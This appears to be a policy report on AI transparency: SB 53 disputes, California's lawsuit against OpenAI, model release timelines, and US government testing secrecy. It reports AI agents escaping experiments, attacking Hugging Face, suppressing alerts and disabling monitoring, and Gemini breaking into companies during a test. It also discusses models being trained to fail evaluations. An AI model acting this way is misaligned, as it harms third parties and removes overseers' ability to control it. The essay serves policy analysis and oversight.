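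Both papers deal largely with models that anyone can download, so their results don't carry over directly to the long system cards that OpenAI or Anthropic publish for their leading models. The usual problem with those cards is that outsiders cannot check the safety section, rather than that it is missing.

All of these studies measure what a document contains, not whether it is correct. If a developer writes that an outside firm tested its model before release, an honest scorer awards the point whether the firm had three months and full access or two days and a restricted version. The scorer would also award the point if the claim were false, unless the outside firm objected.

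### The missing documents of 2025

In 2025 three leading developers released important models without any safety document, and this was the usual complaint about leading developers that year. Publishing such a document was then a voluntary commitment or a custom in the United States.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card in mid-April, about three weeks later. It told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April without a system card, and told critics that the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, also without a system card. When researchers at rival companies criticised this, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, answered that the company had tested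 the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI's model card is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release.

SB 53 would treat these three replies differently. Calling the model "experimental" would probably not be an excuse in itself, since outsiders were already using it. Google would have had to argue that the early access was mainly for evaluation, which is hard to maintain when paying subscribers can use the product.

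OpenAI replied that GPT-4.1 was not a "frontier" model, meaning that it was not the company's most capable, but a weaker model can still be above the computation threshold that California's law uses to define the term. OpenAI did not publish how much computation it used to train GPT-4.1, so an outsider could not have checked whether the law applied.

xAI's case would have been the clearest. If Grok 4 was above the threshold, a report six weeks after release would have been six weeks late, however thoroughly the company had tested the model.

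### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026 and published its system card at the same time. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework, which the law requires it to follow.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the model was the company's first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in that framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework requires special safeguards at this level against a model deceiving its overseers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

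OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said the extra safeguards were required only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the system card. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, so on this reading the extra safeguards were not required.

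Critics disputed both parts of the answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks independently, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous rule before the release.

The second objection is harder to answer from the published documents. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests while it develops better ones. The conclusion in its system card rests partly on its own staff's judgement about an ability that nobody can yet measure well. Even if everything in the card is accurate, readers can't determine from it whether the model needed the safeguards.

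The dispute over wording exposes a weakness in the law, because a court could settle it but only the attorney general can bring the case. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI released a model in breach of its framework and presented a new exception as a clarification, whereas on OpenAI's reading it only explained an existing rule. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No finding or penalty appears to have followed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the office examined the claim and rejected it, is still looking into it or never took it up.

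*Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to design their own safety practices and relies on government to verify what they say. The paper also concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI produced a framework, a system card and a public explanation, but the government has so far produced no verification that the public can see.

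### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but had missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping. It says that by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

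No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are correct, they show how little a completeness score can reveal. A company that describes its monitoring in detail would score well in any of the studies above, even if the monitoring did not work.

The complaint also accuses OpenAI of failing to comply with its own internal policies. Developers can be fined for that under SB 53 if the policy is part of a published framework. But the title page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance instead. One reason may be that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), whereas the penalty under SB 53 is a fine. Another may be that breaking into a company's servers might not do enough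 harm to count as a critical safety incident under SB 53.

OpenAI says that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including by publishing detailed technical and independent reports. In October OpenAI voluntarily reported that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The lawsuit now cites that report against it, so other developers may conclude that it is safer to publish less.

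California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September and says the company has not answered his office's detailed questions, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His office describes what it received as public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI also recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than eighty times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

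Both accounts could be accurate. OpenAI may have published an unusual amount about one attack while withholding details of dozens of other incidents. The public cannot find out from the Office of Emergency Services whether OpenAI reported any of them under SB 53, because the law keeps those reports confidential.

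## How long after a model is in use does the public learn of it?

Known dates for two 2026 releases, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, give a partial answer. Each developer announced its model only after its own staff had started using it, but several weeks before general release. Whether that counts as early or late depends on whether "in use" means use by the developer or by everyone else.

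### Two timelines

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a critic on X in October that the company had trained a Mythos-class model by February, given it first to a few partners to strengthen their cyber defences, and opened it to the public in June, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026). Staff were using the model widely before its development was complete, so internal use probably began in February or earlier.

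The public first heard of Mythos through an accidental exposure, shortly before Anthropic announced it. A few customers were already testing it. A limited release followed in April, and Anthropic extended access to about 200 organisations on 2 June. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5. With that release the public got "its hands on a Mythos-class model", as thezvi wrote in *AI #172*. Fable passes some requests to a weaker model, so the public still could not use all of the new model's capabilities.

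OpenAI first warned about Astra on 7 August. The company could not rule out that the unreleased model would reach the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk, the highest in its safety framework, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). Staff must therefore have been working with the model already. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the critical level, as it describes in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it began giving selected organisations access and said that paying ChatGPT users would follow in the coming days.

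| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| **First internal use** | Exact date unclear; probably February or earlier | Unclear; before 7 August |
| **First notice from the developer** | April; exact date unclear | 7 August |
| **Start of limited release** | April; some customers tested it earlier | 3 September |
| **General access** | 9 June, as Fable 5 | Soon after 3 September; exact date unclear |
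| **From internal use to notice** | Probably at least a month | Unknown |
| **From notice to general access** | 40 to 69 days | At least 27 days |

The one-month estimate assumes that Mythos was first used internally on the last day of February and announced on the first day of April, so the real gap was probably longer.

OpenAI did better than Anthropic in one respect. It warned the public almost four weeks before its first customers got access, though SB 53 did not require it to publish anything about Astra until 3 September. That is close to the 30 days' early access that a June presidential order asks developers to give the US government, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. But the 7 August warning covered only one risk, much less than a system card covers, and its readers still did not know when the model would come out.

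### Why the release date is late for a first disclosure

Stix et al. and Charnock et al. warn that a developer may use a model to build its successor before releasing it to customers. If the public learns of the model only at release, it may already have had important effects.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is trying out a rule that keeps a newly trained frontier model out of research on improving the next generation for 14 days. Staff may still use the model for safety and security work during that time if it has passed internal checks. A future model that followed this rule and otherwise kept to the Mythos schedule could be used to help develop its successor for at least twelve weeks before the public could use it.

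An AI company can make a lot of progress in twelve weeks. The evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the difference, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If they are right, a model can influence the development of its successor before the public knows about either one, under a rule that requires disclosure only at release.

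Outsiders can also be harmed before a release. In May, Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test of its hacking ability. Google disclosed this on 18 September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The public learned of the break-ins at least 110 days after they happened. Developers can run such tests at any time, so a disclosure duty tied to a release date would not have informed the public sooner.

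AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* raises a more general worry about long periods of private use. It points to the scenario *AI 2027*, in which only the leading company and a few senior officials see AI improving explosively, while the public uses models that are months behind. In that scenario, society fails to act partly because most people don't know what the best systems can do. The essay argues that public deployment spreads power more widely and gives safety researchers better models to study and work with. It concedes that giving selected researchers, policymakers and businesses access would bring some of these benefits, and it considers the objection that wide access could make catastrophic misuse more likely.

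A scenario is weak evidence about what will happen, but the argument doesn't depend on its details. A written notice may not be able to replace a release, because people learned what chatbots could do mostly by using them. Most readers may be unmoved or unconvinced by even an accurate notice that an unreleased model does a month of engineering work unaided.

### Announcements that a model will have to wait

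Since September, developers have also made news by holding models back. KTVU reported on 28 September that OpenAI had halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to weigh the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the Wall Street Journal broke the story, and OpenAI had planned to release the model publicly in October.

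The public learns from news of this kind that a model exists and that someone inside the company is worried about it, but not what will happen to the model next. Staff might keep using a model after the company cancels its release, and SB 53 would not require a public report on a model that no outsider can use. The public can therefore get less documentation when a release is cancelled than when it goes ahead, even though people would probably most like to read about a model that was too risky to sell.

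Some of the press misreported Anthropic's announcement of 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". He then listed the steps Anthropic had taken. The company delayed the start of pre-training for its next generation of models from November to January to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better misuse classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's traffic for dangerous uses. And it restricted its staff's use of one frontier model while testing continued.

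*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quoted the passage on paused releases but combined it with the training delay, which made it seem that a finished model was waiting six weeks for its safeguards. The Financial Times headline, *Anthropic delays next model launch to improve safety* (2026), also referred to a launch. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) and *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) treated the release pause and the training delay as separate decisions.

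The confusion matters because the decisions concern different models and carry different risks. The six weeks apply to a model that does not exist yet and cannot hurt anyone. The pause in releases applies to models that Anthropic may already be using, and it lasts until the classifiers are good enough. A reader of the merged version would expect a new product in January, but that is the earliest Anthropic would begin to train one.

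Anthropic gave unusually early notice of the training delay, telling the public about a pre-training run before it had begun. It was much vaguer about the other two decisions. Amodei wrote that the company had "recently" paused general releases, yet Rojas notes that it had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The pause may have begun after that date, or delayed those two models and then ended, or not covered them. On internal use, Amodei referred only to "a frontier model", so outsiders cannot tell which model Anthropic's staff could not fully use, or for how long.

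People outside Anthropic also cannot check how much the training delay will slow the company down. Smaller research projects continue, and Rojas quotes a footnote in which Amodei says they will let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That may be true of the full six weeks, but the setback will be shorter if the smaller projects make up some of the time.

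### What the Mythos rollout shows about early notice

The main practical argument for early notice is that it gives defenders time to prepare. Amodei says the four months between training and public release gave many companies that time, and Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports the delay as part of his defence of Anthropic's safety record. The claim is plausible, though Amodei has the most to gain from it.

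Much of this benefit came from access to Mythos rather than from notice of it. A partner with Mythos could search its own software for flaws. A hospital without it learned in April that a machine could now find thousands of such flaws, and could install updates faster, but could not find out which flaws in its own systems mattered. It still gained indirectly if the companies that write its software were partners and sent out repairs. If it relied on a program whose maker was not a partner, the several weeks' notice mostly gave it cause for worry. Anthropic extended access to about 200 organisations only a week before general release, so the newcomers got very little of the head start.

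Early notice is also supposed to let outsiders object while the developer can still change its plans. Mythos provides little evidence of this, because the clearest successful objection came after release. Fable 5 at first passed some requests to a weaker model without telling the user. Two days after the launch, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had responded to a backlash by promising to show users every such switch and give software developers a reason for each refusal. The company kept the restrictions, partly to stop customers from using Fable to build rival models. People won the change quickly once they knew about the practice, but a notice in April that covered the model's hacking ability and not the restrictions planned for its customers would not have helped them.

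Others fear that an announcement alerts attackers. Anthropic's April announcement revealed that AI could now find serious flaws across major operating systems, which might have encouraged some attackers to try with the models they had, but it did not give them access to Mythos. The danger that critics worried about most arose in June, when anyone could use Fable and try to get around its safeguards. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* calls the cautious rollout justified but says that people apparently broke through the guardrails shortly after the release. If so, attackers gained more from access than from the earlier publicity, and the time between the two helped defenders.

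The timing doesn't show whether the announcement made rivals hurry. OpenAI declared Astra a critical cyber risk between four and five months after the limited release of Mythos. The company may have been hurrying to catch up, but developers order chips years ahead and train for months, so OpenAI may well have had most of its plans in place by April.

Amodei believes that publicity can also push rivals towards responsible practices. He says job candidates tell the companies they turn down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and those companies soon take an interest in it. Customers and the media sometimes exert the same pressure. This requires Anthropic's precautions to be public, which gives it a reason to announce a delay as well as to make one. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but objects that Anthropic is racing towards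 both safer practices and superintelligence, and draws its rivals into both races. A public delay could persuade a competitor to be more careful, or show it when to push ahead. No rival had followed Anthropic's example by the day of the announcement, so there is no case yet to test this on.

The best argument for delaying disclosure may be that nobody can check an early claim. In April, outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for why it was holding Mythos back. Safety was one reason, but the company had also said that the model was very expensive to run and that it was working to make it cheaper before any general release. Even without the safety concerns, Anthropic might have waited for some of the four months that Amodei now counts as a sacrifice. The claims about the model's abilities became easier to judge in June, because independent users could try Fable. Stratechery found that it made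 other leading models "feel small and dumb", and so found Anthropic's claims about its hacking skills believable.

The public can check a company's claims about a product once it is released, but somebody has to look inside the company to confirm claims about restricted internal use or a postponed training run. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture what it calls "employee-like access", according to Johnson. thezvi thinks that evaluators are not getting everything the phrase implies, because even a company with good intentions has intellectual property to protect. Still, an evaluator doesn't need to see a model's design to confirm that a training run has not started, so letting one check this would pose fairly little risk to Anthropic's intellectual property.

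### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic published all this eleven days after its shares began trading on 19 November. A listed company in the United States has to follow Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2000. If the company or one of its senior officials gives important unpublished information to investment professionals, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, the company must also give it to the public. It must do so at the same time if the disclosure was deliberate, or promptly, usually within a day, if it was accidental. Information counts as important if a reasonable investor would probably want it before deciding whether to buy or sell.

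Regulation FD controls who hears news first. It does not require a company to announce every delay, although other rules forbid misleading investors and require regular reports. Before the listing, Amodei could have privately told a few fund managers that training would start late, and the rule would not have applied. Now he has to tell everyone or keep quiet. This should reduce private tips, but it may also discourage developers from sharing tentative concerns, because an informal remark can now require a public announcement that moves the share price.

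Limited releases can continue, since the rule exempts people who expressly agree to keep the information confidential, but they need more care. If a listed developer gives 200 organisations early access to a model, each of them learns something that could be worth money on the stock market. A bank that tests the model in one department and trades the developer's shares in another would have to keep the two apart, because trading on the information could break the law on insider dealing. Bringing in more partners to help defenders prepare also means trusting more people with this information.

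The news was out before the market opened on 30 November. The Austrian site finanzen.at linked to the Financial Times story at 15:09, which is 9:09 in New York if the timestamp shows local time, twenty-one minutes before trading starts. Anthropic's shares, which had closed at $91.88 the previous Friday, opened at $96.71 and finished the day at $106.45, up 15.9 per cent, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German investment article. It also cites an estimate that the company gained about $190 billion in market value.

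The day's prices are weak evidence that investors like safety delays. Only a third of the rise had happened by the opening, when traders had already had a chance to read that training would start late. The rest came during the day, and *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* lists other possible causes: reports of a coming announcement on encryption, speculation about strong November revenue, and the share's entry that evening into the MSCI indices, which obliges funds that track them to buy. Still, the delay did not frighten investors, which counts somewhat against any developer's claim that telling its shareholders about a safety delay would be too damaging.

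The essay also moved other companies' shares. Amodei explained that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own as a security measure, and that Claude had sped up the work. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday, which sell business software, fell during the day, Mynavi News reports. Investors read a remark about security as a forecast for the software industry. Lawyers at listed developers will probably want to review future safety essays line by line before publication, which takes time and tends to remove informative details.

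It is also unclear whether Anthropic decided on the delay before it sold shares to the public on 19 November, the month pre-training was due to begin. If it did, the delay might have mattered to buyers, and whether Anthropic had to tell them would depend on how important the delay was and what the prospectus said about training plans. If it decided afterwards, it told the market within eleven days. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted a similar coincidence in June, when Anthropic called for an industry-wide slowdown days after it had reportedly filed confidentially for the listing. Neither coincidence shows that the company chose its dates with investors in mind. But a developer that attracts shareholders partly through its reputation for caution has a reason to publicise delays it chooses that does not apply to delays caused by accidents.

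## What do governments learn first, and what do they keep secret?

A government can know about a model weeks before customers or shareholders do. EU law requires developers to give advance notice, while the United States relies on them to volunteer their models under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The White House has not published the detailed rules for what happens after a developer volunteers a model.

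### The order of 2 June, step by step

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials sixty days to prepare a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers.

A developer begins by asking the government whether a model, which may still be in development, is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". No company has to ask. The order sets no penalty for not asking, and no computation or revenue threshold for when a company should ask.

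Agencies then apply the classified test. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, decides after consulting the White House and other agencies. The test measures only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone design a biological weapon but was bad at hacking would apparently fall outside the order.

A developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to thirty days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The period ends when that limited release begins, which may be long before the public can use the model, though press reports often describe it as thirty days before release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still comply with the order. Access is subject to conditions on confidentiality, intellectual property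 and nondisclosure.

Finally, the developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, with the stated purpose of promoting secure innovation and strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Another part of the order directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. That could help organisations like those that read about Mythos in April but could not use it. The order does not specify how long the partners' head start lasts or require anyone to tell the public or Congress that a covered model exists.

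An early, unsigned draft would have made the process mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a later draft, in May, made it voluntary but allowed the government up to ninety days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to fourteen. Trump called off a first signing, saying he did not want the government to slow innovation. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, describes the signed text as nearly identical to a leaked draft that Politico published on 22 May. That leak was the only reason outsiders could read most of the order eleven days before it took effect.

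### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or government approval for new models. Officials still keep whatever powers other laws give them, and the Commerce Department reportedly used one ten days after the order to put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls reportedly lasted from 12 to 30 June. Fable 5 had been available to the public for three days when they began.

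Users could see that a model had gone offline but not the evidence behind the decision. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), seems to have tested the model days earlier. But the article describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which CAISI's evaluations counted for little. CAISI also had only a minor role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

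If Transformer is right, publishing the test results would not have explained why the government acted. Outsiders needed a statement of which law the department used, what risk it saw and what Anthropic had to do to get the restriction lifted. Officials could have provided that without describing any method of attack. Other developers would want to read it too, because a company might hesitate to volunteer a model for testing if a worrying result could lead to export controls.

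### What is public about the August framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final and that the administration would discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, noted that the testing metrics were also secret. The document was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* described what outsiders did and did not know. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* provides some of the other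 details.

| Part of the framework | What the public knows |
|---|---|
| **Text** | Unpublished in September; the White House had no plan to release details |
| **Participants** | No official list; the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI says it submitted Astra |
| **Test and threshold** | Classified; reportedly aimed only at the top models of American developers |
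| **Trusted partners** | No official list; the order gives only the purpose of choosing them |
| **Results** | Neither the government nor the developer has to publish them, or to confirm that a test took place |

The administration has given few reasons for this secrecy. The order refers to "new national security considerations", and the White House did not respond to repeated requests for comment from CBS News in September. A commentator at Semafor argues that the framework is mainly useful for giving the government a head start in learning what new models can do, and that because this helps with both attack and defence in cyberspace, the government would want to keep it private anyway.

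The same commentator suspects there isn't much to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. If the standards are still rudimentary, publishing them would reveal little and let outside experts suggest improvements.

The secrecy also affects developers unequally. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published. A large company that has read the rules can plan a release around them. An open-source developer arguably needs the rules even more, because once it posts a model's weights for anyone to download, it can no longer offer the government thirty days' early access.

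The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has also urged the White House to publish. By early September, federal agencies were facing a lawsuit over the framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The order creates no right enforceable in court, so a plaintiff has to rely on some other law.

### How the testing centre stopped publishing

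CAISI is a small civilian body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It used to publish assessments of individual models, and a web page going missing was the first sign of a problem.

On 5 May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements allowed government testing before and after release, and let the companies supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). They built on 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which CAISI had since renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security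 Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

By 11 May the page was gone. The link led to an error message and later to CAISI's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). In June The Wall Street Journal's *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported, citing unnamed sources, that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished the executive order.

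Officials may have removed the page because they did not want to advertise one testing system while they were designing another. But the announcement had been public for days and the press had reported it, so removing the page protected no secret. It mostly confused readers, who could not tell in mid-May whether the agreements had ended, changed or become confidential.

The more important change came in June, when officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the new order, according to The Wall Street Journal. CAISI kept testing models and advising other agencies. The newspaper's sources said some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. If those officials are right, the halt was at least partly about who would control testing, which is no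 reason to keep the results from the public.

At least one assessment still came out. In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. That is a useful warning, but attackers can also learn from it which model will help them. An American company that offers its model only through its own servers can respond to such a finding by tightening the model's safeguards, but nobody can recall downloaded copies of Kimi K3. So if security were the only reason for the halt, officials would have had more cause to withhold the Kimi K3 assessment than some of the assessments of American models.

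Members of both parties objected to the halt. In a letter of 26 June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd, a Republican, accepted that the NSA should help protect infrastructure. He argued that publication helps American researchers and has warned businesses about security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. He also read the executive order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The wording is ambiguous, because the director's "determination" might refer only to which models are covered.

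Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, sent the Commerce Department a sharper letter in August. He asked for the specific justification for removing the May page and blocking the reports. He also complained that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship, although CAISI was supposed to publish such work where appropriate under the administration's own AI plan. Findings on whether a chatbot repeats Communist Party talking points would give a hacker little help, so the cybersecurity argument does not obviously justify omitting them. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that other lawmakers attacked an "ad-hoc" AI strategy.

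CAISI, which the administration has since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still publishes general guidance. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that CAISI wrote with two security agencies. They cover incidents during training and testing, and one is to notify the government. A company can use this advice without learning how any particular model performed.

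On 8 November AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* cited two former officials who said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent director. The White House had forced out one director in April within days of his appointment, and his successor had resigned in July. Some critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others told AP that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence, and perhaps a budget above its current $10 million a year.

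AP's sources described a reporting line, and neither alleged that anyone had changed a finding. But an informal arrangement makes interference harder to detect, because there may be no written order to disclose. A published rule on who approves the centre's reports, with a record of any that officials blocked, would let outsiders tell whether the White House was supporting the centre or censoring it.

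### What the White House Accord left out

The administration has been much more open about the promises it obtained from companies. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments.

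Under the Accord, each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, to have an internal team check that monitoring, to hire an outside auditor to check both, and to have an independent committee of its board review the auditor's reports. The controls have to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent models from hacking into systems. The Accord covers risks that the June order's test leaves out.

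The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes, although Trump called it "morally binding". Neither law firm mentions any duty under it to announce a new model, publish an audit or send one to the government. Its audits go to a committee of the audited company's own board. From 2028, the Illinois law will require developers to publish at least a redacted audit report.

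When officials met the signatories on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they would put internal controls in place, all by 31 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then. The White House published these deadlines, so outsiders can ask whether each company met them, but it will be much harder for them to learn what the auditor found.

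### How Britain's institute publishes

Like CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release and lacks direct regulatory powers. It has almost six times CAISI's funding, according to Transformer, or about eight times, according to AP. The two institutes have a memorandum of understanding to share research and model testing.

Developers publish some of AISI's pre-release results. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by AISI, a British government body, and none found by CAISI, its American counterpart. CAISI may have found some too and reported them privately, so the cards do not show that its tests were worse.

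Under this method, the public gets the results when the developer publishes its card, usually at release, and the developer decides which findings to include and how to word them. AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 under their own names in the month the model was released. They did not need the developer's cooperation because they could download the model. But a tester that publishes findings about a model still inside a company, against the developer's wishes, risks losing access to the next one.

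The British government can presumably stop its own institute, AISI, from publishing, just as the White House stopped CAISI. But AISI has so far published findings despite its close ties to ministers and intelligence agencies. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, as interim director. AISI's record weakens the fear that closer ties to the White House must silence CAISI. Publication depends more on whether the people in charge want the results released.

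### Which secrets does security justify?

The security case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions. A detailed task about breaking into a power company's network could teach an attacker how to do it, and a full set of tasks would show which weaknesses worry the NSA.

Publication would also spoil the test. A high score brings extra scrutiny, so an AI developer that knew the NSA's questions could train its model to fail them and escape the framework with the model's abilities intact. Critics compare the secret framework with crash tests for cars, whose results the American government publishes, but a carmaker that prepares for a known crash test has to build a car that protects people in that kind of crash.

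Publishing an exact threshold would create a similar problem, since a developer could aim just below it. A rough description, such as whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws without human help, would give away much less. Small developers need at least a rough description to judge whether to volunteer a model. Without one, the government depends on companies to guess correctly whether their models are dangerous enough to interest it.

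Results should probably become public in stages. Officials have good reason to withhold details of a software flaw until the software's maker has fixed it. They have less reason to withhold general findings about what a model can do once the model is on sale, particularly as developers publish such findings themselves. Hospitals and banks could use independent findings. If the NSA classifies its results, a developer that receives them can't put them in its system card, and California's SB 53 allows the developer to leave them out of its transparency report on national security grounds.

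Most of the framework's text probably describes how a company applies, what officials may do with the model during the thirty days, and who may see the results. Outsiders cannot tell from the order whether intelligence agencies may use a borrowed model for their own operations, or keep what they learn from it for later attacks. The government could publish the procedural passages with the sensitive parts removed, since they would help few attackers, though passages on actual operations might need to stay secret.

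There seems to be no security reason to hide which companies take part. The White House named all six signatories of the Accord, CAISI named its testing partners on a page that officials later removed, and Sam Altman publicly confirmed that OpenAI had submitted Astra. A list of individual models with dates would be more sensitive, because rivals and investors could infer from it that a release was close. The government could avoid this by naming only the companies, on a fixed date each quarter. Companies missing from the list might face pressure to join, which some would dislike, but that would not endanger national security.

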